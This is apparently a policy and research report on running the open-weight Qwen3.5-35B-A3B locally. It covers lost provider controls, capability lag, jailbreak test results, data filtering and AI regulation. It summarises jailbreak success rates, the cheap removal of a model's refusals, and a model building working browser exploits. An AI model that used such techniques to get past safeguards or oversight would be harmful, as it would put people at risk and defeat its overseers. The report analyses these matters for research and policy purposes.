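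A survey could reach people whose machines scanners can't detect and ask what they do with the model. No 2026 survey of developers or companies appears to have separated people who run Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on their own hardware from those who use it through a hosting company. The questions would have to make this distinction explicit. "Do you use Qwen?" would group home users with customers of DeepInfra and Alibaba's hosted Flash. "Do you use local models?" would cover every other open model too, and some people would say yes because their company runs one on a server in another country.

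The choice of respondents matters as much. Readers of a forum about local models would report far more use than programmers in general, and employees may not know which model is inside a product their company bought. The companies listed in the November 2026 report on Chinese models by two House committee chairs can't provide a rate of use, because they are examples rather than a sample.

Surveys could also include a question about how much text people give the model, which would show whether anyone outside a few experiments uses the million-token window. The graphics card, the model file and the server's list of models don't show this, because they are the same whether the window holds one page or 2,000.

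The hardware and the model file are also the same whatever the text is about. A lawyer searching a client's contracts and a fraudster writing thousands of personalised scam messages could own the same RTX 5090 and download the same 22 GB file. The lawyer might describe this work in an anonymous survey, but the fraudster has good reason to lie.

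## Safety evidence: what changes when the user runs the model

When someone runs Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at home, Alibaba can't read the prompts, block the user or recall the model file. In outside tests, models from the same family resisted most attempts to get harmful answers, though results varied widely between tests. The 35B-A3B is well behind the best hosted models, which limits both its usefulness and the harm it can do. For most purposes, good or bad, being able to run it privately matters more than the million-token window.

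### Controls on a hosted model and a local copy

The table compares five controls that a provider has over a hosted model with what happens to each on a home machine.

| Control | Hosted model | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The provider can store and search requests | Any logs stay on the user's machine |
| Account bans | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
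| Output filters | A separate program can check answers before the user sees them | The user decides whether to run one |
| Corrections after release | The provider can update the model for everyone at once | Each user has to download a new file |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Whoever operates the model has to apply these controls. DeepInfra can log and filter requests to its hosted copy of the 35B-A3B, and a company that runs the model on an office server can do the same with its employees' requests. At home, the operator and the user are usually the same person, so the controls work only if users apply them to themselves.

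Corrections can reach local users slowly. People who had downloaded Qwen3.5 with its faulty chat template had to learn about the fix and then replace their files or the template. A safety fix would spread the same way, except that someone who wanted the unsafe behaviour would have a reason to keep the old file.

A provider can also choose its customers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model skilled at hacking. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. A developer can't limit the release of an open-weight model this way, because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

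### What OpenAI could see of two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

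OpenAI could see which languages the operators wrote in and that they connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. It could also read their draft articles, pitches to editors and social media comments. The most revealing material was the Russian accounts' reports to their superiors, which gave information about campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia. Those accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write such reports, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

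If the operators had used a local model, the articles and posts would still have been public, but OpenAI would not have had the drafts or reports. A model like the 35B-A3B could probably have done much of this work, since improving articles and summarising activities are ordinary writing tasks. This is conjecture, because outsiders would have no comparable record of a campaign run on a home machine.

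Logs and bans have limits too. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but operators used VPNs to get around that. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT for that whole time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that runs on its own service, and when users move to a local model, outsiders lose even that partial view.

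### How capable the model is

Epoch AI scored Qwen3.5-Flash, the hosted version of the 35B-A3B, at 144 on its capability index when the top score was 173. Flash had dropped from 28th place at its release to 106th of 248 models. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The gap varies greatly between tests, as some of Epoch AI's results show.

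| Test | Qwen3.5-Flash | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 82% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 84% | 100% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 20% | 94% |
| Hard optimisation problems in programming (ALE-Bench) | 266 | 3,036 |
| Running a simulated vending-machine business (Vending-Bench 2) | $463 | $16,843 |

Flash does well on exam questions, which have short, definite answers. It does far worse at recalling facts and at the two tasks that require a long series of good decisions. Those two tasks are probably a better guide to its potential for misuse than the exams, since a serious cyberattack or fraud also takes many steps.

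News reports often describe open models as only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because this measure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The measure also leaves out models that the labs haven't released.

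The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025.

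The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably more reliable.

All these estimates describe the largest open models, which don't fit on a home card. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1,400 GB and need 41 cards sold as 32 GB, before any cache.

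Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, put models that fit on one gaming card 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks. It assumed an RTX 5090 at under $2,500, less than half what a new one cost a year later.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B seems to fall at the upper end of that range. An earlier Epoch AI table gives a score of about 140 to OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, a hosted model released 13 months before Flash. Flash scores slightly higher, at 144, though Epoch AI may have adjusted the scale between the two pages.

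Small models are improving quickly. By May 2026 the 27B version of Qwen3.6, which takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, nearly matched a model with 284 billion parameters on one combined index, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Osman (2026), whose company works on local AI, predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was one of the two models that AISI found to be only four to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

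### Tests of the model's refusals

Neither table of results on Alibaba's model card includes a safety test. Alibaba may have run safety tests without reporting them there, but the most useful published safety results come from outside researchers.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest evaluation, *aiXamine*, with 46 tests on 121 models. They accessed hosted models over the internet and ran open ones on their own machines. The table gives four of their nine scores, from 0 to 100 (higher is better), for the 35B-A3B and three other models.

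| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Safety alignment | Answering harmless requests | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 98.7 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | 73.6 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 69.6 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreak tests used manipulative instructions, disguised text, and a second AI model that kept rewriting the request. The 35B-A3B did slightly better on them than Claude 4.5. "Safety alignment" covers a wider range of harmful content, including misinformation and ethical problems, and doesn't focus on jailbreaks. The five Qwen3.5 models had the five lowest safety alignment scores among the 20 models with the best overall results.

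These results suggest that Alibaba trained the models well against familiar attacks but less thoroughly on the wider range of harmful content. Deniz and colleagues found uneven protection in other models too. On the jailbreak tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 47 points.

The privacy score measures whether a model reveals personal information, for example by repeating email addresses from its training data or by failing to refuse a request for someone's bank details. It does not measure whether the user's documents stay on the machine. A low score could still matter if several people share a local model that has access to personal files.

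Deniz and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send any number of prompts but has no access to the model's internals. This assumption is realistic for a hosted model, but a local user has the weights. Deniz and colleagues also left providers' content filters on, so a hosted model's score may reflect the filter as well as the model's training.

*SafeRI* (2026) reported a much worse result for the same type of attack. It tested the smaller Qwen3.5-9B with PAIR, the method in which a second AI rewrites the request. The attack succeeded for 20.0% of harmful requests after one attempt and 25.3% after ten. In *aiXamine*, the 9B averaged 98.8 over three jailbreak tests, one of which was PAIR. Even if it scored 100 on the other two, its PAIR score was at least 96.4, so fewer than 4% of those attacks succeeded.

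The two projects may have used different requests, attacking models or standards for what counts as harmful help, and any of these differences can change the result. A single jailbreak score is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety. The results after ten attempts are more relevant to home use, because no provider will notice repeated failed attempts and close the account.

Qwen did better than most of the models it was compared with in safety tests in other languages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 224 Korean prompts, most of them conversations that worked towards a harmful goal over several messages. With thinking off, the attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Qwen3.5, in an unspecified size, and 66.1% of the time against GLM-5.1. The report's own model did best, at 12.1%. In a Chinese test, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), the large Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had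 the lowest rate of unsafe answers among four models, at 11.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest, at 28.4%. The rate of unsafe answers detailed enough to act on was 4.2% for Qwen and 18.6% for Kimi.

Fasano and colleagues found much weaker protection in GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, the difference between GLM and Qwen in the Korean test makes it plausible that open models vary this much.

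All these tests used models as their developers released them. People can remove the safeguards from open weights, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Trained refusals are therefore most useful for preventing casual misuse and protecting users who want a cautious model.

Changes made for other reasons can also affect safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a model's safety properties don't automatically carry over to modified versions. It proposes a "Safety Card" that records whether anyone has retested the model since it was modified, how it responds to direct and disguised requests, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Quantized copies are modified versions, and the compression tests described earlier didn't measure their refusals.

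### Safeguards that survive modification

A refusal stops a model from giving an answer it could otherwise produce. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. Someone who later modifies the model then has to supply that knowledge, which is harder than changing how the model responds to a request.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards added after the main training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks.

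But the filtered models could still use the filtered-out information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have that information. The models were also much smaller than the 35B-A3B, and the tests covered only one subject.

Moonshot later tried removing some of the training data for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. For the open release, Moonshot took security-related material out of two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. It then tested the model on writing working attacks for recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material left in.

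This effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, for two likely reasons. Moonshot filtered data only in the later stages of training, so the model could have learned about security earlier. Hacking also draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for programmers. Filtering may work better for specialised facts that have few other uses, but the experiments differ too much in size, subject and method to settle this.

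Any such safeguard has to be in place before release. Alibaba could use it in a later model, but that wouldn't change the copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that people already have. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the 35B-A3B lacks particular kinds of dangerous knowledge.

### What a million-token window adds

Private document analysis is the clearest benefit of running the model at home. A lawyer can search a client's contracts without sending them to another company, as long as the software doesn't use outside services such as web search. The same privacy would help a criminal sort through stolen files.

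Neither of them gains much from the full window. By the earlier estimate, an RTX 5090 would need 14 to 27 minutes to process a million-token prompt, which works out to roughly 50 to 100 million tokens a day. At the speed Hardware Corner measured for 131K tokens, it could process at least 280 million a day in shorter prompts, not counting the time to write answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, splitting the text also produced more accurate answers when it was near a million tokens long. The long window is mainly useful when someone doesn't know in advance which passages belong together, and the model is weak at that kind of question.

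Long agent runs don't necessarily need a long window. Jannasch kept a similar model coding for more than four hours by dropping the oldest tokens. A larger window would let an agent keep more of its earlier commands and results in context, which might help it avoid repeating mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured whether this helps the 35B-A3B at a million tokens, and the model's Vending-Bench 2 result suggests that it has problems besides memory.

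A stronger open model, GLM-5.3, has already carried out a harmful task by itself in a controlled test. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying faults and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The test is strong evidence about GLM-5.3 but provides little evidence about the 35B-A3B, a much weaker agent. If Osman's forecast is right, though, consumer graphics cards could run models close to GLM-5.3's level within a couple of years.

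A million-token context could also weaken data filtering. It can hold several technical books, so a user could supply much of what a developer had removed from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* showed that models can use such information when it is in the prompt. We don't know whether a small model could usefully combine information across so much text, and the 35B-A3B's weakness at this length on questions that draw on two passages is a reason for doubt.

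It is also unclear whether the model still refuses harmful requests in a very long prompt. The Korean conversations had a median of six messages, and the longest had 78. A 4-bit cache changed the similar Qwen3.6's predictions most on long documents, so it might also make refusals more or less likely in long prompts. Researchers could test this by placing the same harmful requests after texts of different lengths, with both a 4-bit and a 16-bit cache.

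Researchers can run such tests because they have the weights. Unsloth could compress one type of layer at a time, and Liu and colleagues could retrain the model for their reading method. Deniz and colleagues used other open models to study why some lose robustness when developers train them on another model's answers. One model's score for handling misleading changes in wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after this training. They compared the numbers inside the original and retrained models and found that the training had almost completely changed how the model represented the same text.

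A downloaded file also stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment years later. A provider can update or withdraw a hosted model, which may make earlier results impossible to check. Researchers who use local models still need to record exactly which file they tested, since suppliers sometimes replace their files.

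## Laws and proposals: which rules reach a downloadable model of this size

Most AI rules apply either to the company that releases a model or to someone who uses one for a regulated purpose, such as hiring. Under the EU's AI Act, Alibaba has two main duties for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a person who runs it privately at home has none. The United States and China have focused on more advanced models. Most proposed rules would affect future releases, not the copies people already have.

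### What the EU requires of Alibaba

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single multiplications or additions) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding but will guide enforcement, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

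The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, even if it gives the model away. Article 2 of the Act (reproduced in a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke) covers providers based outside the EU, so Alibaba's location doesn't exempt it.

Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

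To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider must not make money from that access. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model would be disqualified if its provider charged for commercial use or collected users' personal data in exchange for access, except for security purposes. The 35B-A3B's Apache 2.0 licence appears to meet these conditions. Alibaba also sells access to the hosted version, Flash, but this probably doesn't affect the exemption because nobody has to buy it to use the download. Flash itself doesn't qualify because its weights are closed.

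The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, six months before the model's release, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed other parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk uses, new prohibited categories and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. Negotiators had agreed in May to keep Article 53's original timetable, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

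If Alibaba broke these rules, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also tell Alibaba to withdraw or recall the model, but existing copies would remain.

The Act affects existing copies more through its rules on use. A company that ranks job applicants with a local copy is operating a high-risk system, however small the model is. The Omnibus postponed the duties for such systems to 2027 and 2028. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That would include Alibaba's own chat products, but a recruitment firm that builds its software on downloaded weights would normally answer to national authorities.

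People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities have no duties under the Act as users. Laws on fraud, hacking and harassment still apply to them.

### The systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider loses the open-source exemption and has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of training compute is:

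training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations come from running the model on a token, as in prefill. The other four come from working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards. With 3 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens, the figure published for the earlier Qwen3, the estimate is:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

This is above the threshold for a general-purpose model but only about a fifteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The token count is illustrative because it comes from an earlier generation, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would have needed about 556 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention and any training after the main run, but they would have to raise the total about fifteenfold to change the result.

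The same token count gives these estimates for the open Qwen3.5 models released in February:

| Model | Active parameters | Training operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

The 27B has the fewest total parameters but comes closest to the threshold because it uses all of them for every token. The 397B, the largest model in the family, is well below the 27B. Training compute is therefore only a rough guide to capability, even among models from one developer.

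Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same parameter counts as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and is better at fixing software bugs, but the formula gives both models the same training compute if they trained on the same number of tokens. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, or let it reason for longer before it replies, which adds no training compute. Older models stay above the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 60 times the estimate for the 35B-A3B.

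A fixed threshold lets a developer calculate before training whether a model will exceed it, and a regulator doesn't have to choose between benchmarks that disagree. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. One sign of wide reach is at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That test suits a hosted service with customer accounts better than a downloadable model, whose users don't have to register with Alibaba.

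### When someone who modifies the model becomes its provider

Many people publish altered versions of Qwen3.5. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and that their duties then cover only the modification. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach this level, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

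On the illustrative figures, a third of the 35B-A3B's training compute is about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to train the model on another 12 trillion tokens. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, if the original compute is unknown, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still enough for nearly two trillion tokens.

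Quantization involves little or no training, so it falls far below both limits. By this measure, Unsloth and the other suppliers of GGUF files aren't providers of the model, and someone who adapts it to a company's documents isn't one either.

Changes that matter for safety can also fall below the limit. Training the 35B-A3B on 300 million tokens, the most that *Deep Ignorance* used in trying to restore dangerous knowledge, would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one six-thousandth of even the lower limit. Someone could therefore make the model considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider. The high limit spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork, but it leaves the Act to deal with harmful modifications mainly through rules on how people use the result.

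### American controls on hosted models

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence and argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without authority from Congress.

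Within days the administration used a different power, export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. This included foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models, including the publicly available Fable 5, for all customers worldwide. They returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the episode as chaotic.

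These events lead some critics to doubt that the framework is voluntary, since a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and reports that the administration finished it in early August without publishing it.

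Anthropic could comply at once because the models ran on servers it controlled. The Commerce Department might try to make American websites remove Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but people could still get it from Chinese sites or from each other.

American export rules have also generally not covered published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 rule on exporting model weights, since rescinded, that excluded those anyone could download. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. Khawam still sees a role for export controls, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

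### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its scope included where the models came from, how their developers trained them, and whether American companies had a good alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

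The main evidence comes from three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only after an outside developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

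The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Automatic and repeated downloads inflate the counts for both Chinese and American models, so this share is more informative than a total. It supports the claim that Chinese models are common, and the company records show that at least some of their use is commercially important.

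The security argument starts with a comparison to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In their foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs recall that the House intelligence committee warned about the companies' equipment in 2012, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that AI models will be even harder to remove, because people can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

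The comparison is strongest on traceability, as the Cursor case illustrates. It is weaker on how hard a model is to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The comparison is weakest on spying. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, and a copy of Qwen on a home computer without internet access can't send data at all.

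Running a model locally doesn't remove its faults. Researchers cited in the report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A user could put that code into a product without noticing the security flaws. Testing can find such behaviour if the tester thinks to try the right topics.

The chairs' other concern is hacking. They cite an estimate that someone spent $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to 3–6%. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn. Both examples are serious, but neither involves the 35B-A3B, which is much less capable than Zhipu's model. They support concern about the largest open models more than about this one.

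The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" identifying the models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

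These proposals are not law, and they wouldn't stop anyone from using Qwen privately. A contractor who runs it on a laptop would have to stop using it for federal work. Enforcement would depend largely on honest disclosure, since one can rarely tell from a finished document or program which model helped write it.

### China's policy on releasing weights

The Chinese government supports open models but wants more control over the most capable ones. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development in July while also stressing security. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank.

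Cheung and Wang expect a three-level system. Developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. They think open release helps China make up for its shortage of computing power, partly by giving domestic chipmakers a model to design for.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the strictest category would ban exports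 of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

Under this draft, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would be exempt because it is already public. Future releases are less certain because the government could refuse even a simplified licence. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of models but wasn't doing so yet. Alibaba's release of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, nearly three weeks after the public consultation closed, fits that view.

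In its order to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department counted a foreigner's access to a model on an American server as an export. The Chinese draft would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Alibaba could keep selling Flash abroad even if it needed permission to publish a new model's weights.

### Proposals for open weights

**Keeping release open.** Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance has urged Congress to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across many industries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that rules impeding American open-weight developers could be the greatest threat to the country's lead in AI. Technology companies signed a letter against a ban on open weights, and OpenAI joined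 them days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American releases.

Competition is the most persuasive part of this case. If the United States restricted its own developers, users could switch to Chinese models that are already free to download. Another article in Just Security develops this objection. Openness also lets people analyze documents privately and do research that requires access to the weights.

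Opponents reply that a release is permanent and that people can easily remove a model's refusals. This objection is strong for a model that can build working cyberattacks by itself, but much weaker for the 35B-A3B, which is less capable than many hosted models that a criminal could try to misuse. A policy of open release does not affect existing copies, but it lets download sites keep supplying new ones.

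Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones because the developer can't correct every copy later. Test results could also lead the developer to filter its next model's training data.

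An American testing rule would be hard to impose on Alibaba, and one aimed at the most advanced models would probably not cover a model of this size. Testing the original weights also doesn't establish how a modified copy behaves. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that the United States should instead make developing safer open models a national priority. That could work without Alibaba's cooperation, but only if the safer models were also good and cheap enough that people chose them. Neither approach would affect copies that people have already downloaded.

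The House chairs would limit where Chinese models can run. A government can enforce such limits through its own contracts without controlling the weights, and the limits would also cover copies downloaded years earlier. But a ban based on origin would exclude a Chinese model that had passed careful tests, even while allowing an untested American one. The chairs' proposal for systematic evaluation could partly answer this objection if the results counted towards waivers.

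Restrictions on foreign users would be more intrusive. Export controls on open models would require developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access. A third Just Security article argues that this would harm American innovation and do little about misuse at home. These checks also wouldn't stop a permitted user from passing on the file.

Some measures and proposals address misuse and defences. The June order set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software vulnerabilities and fixes. The House chairs also want more sharing of threat information, alongside their restrictions on suppliers. In their letter, the technology companies ask for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying of American models' outputs, instead of broad limits on the technique.

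Of these measures, only better defences protect against a copy of a model on a criminal's own computer, because they work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI. For example, delivering software fixes to users sooner would leave less time for attacks like the ones GLM-5.3 built against Firefox.

Defences are slow and expensive to maintain, though, and many hospitals and small companies take months to install updates. Software fixes also don't stop fraud or propaganda, which target people. Police can prosecute a fraudster for the messages sent, but they usually start only after someone has lost money, and when the model runs at home they have no provider logs to help them trace the sender.
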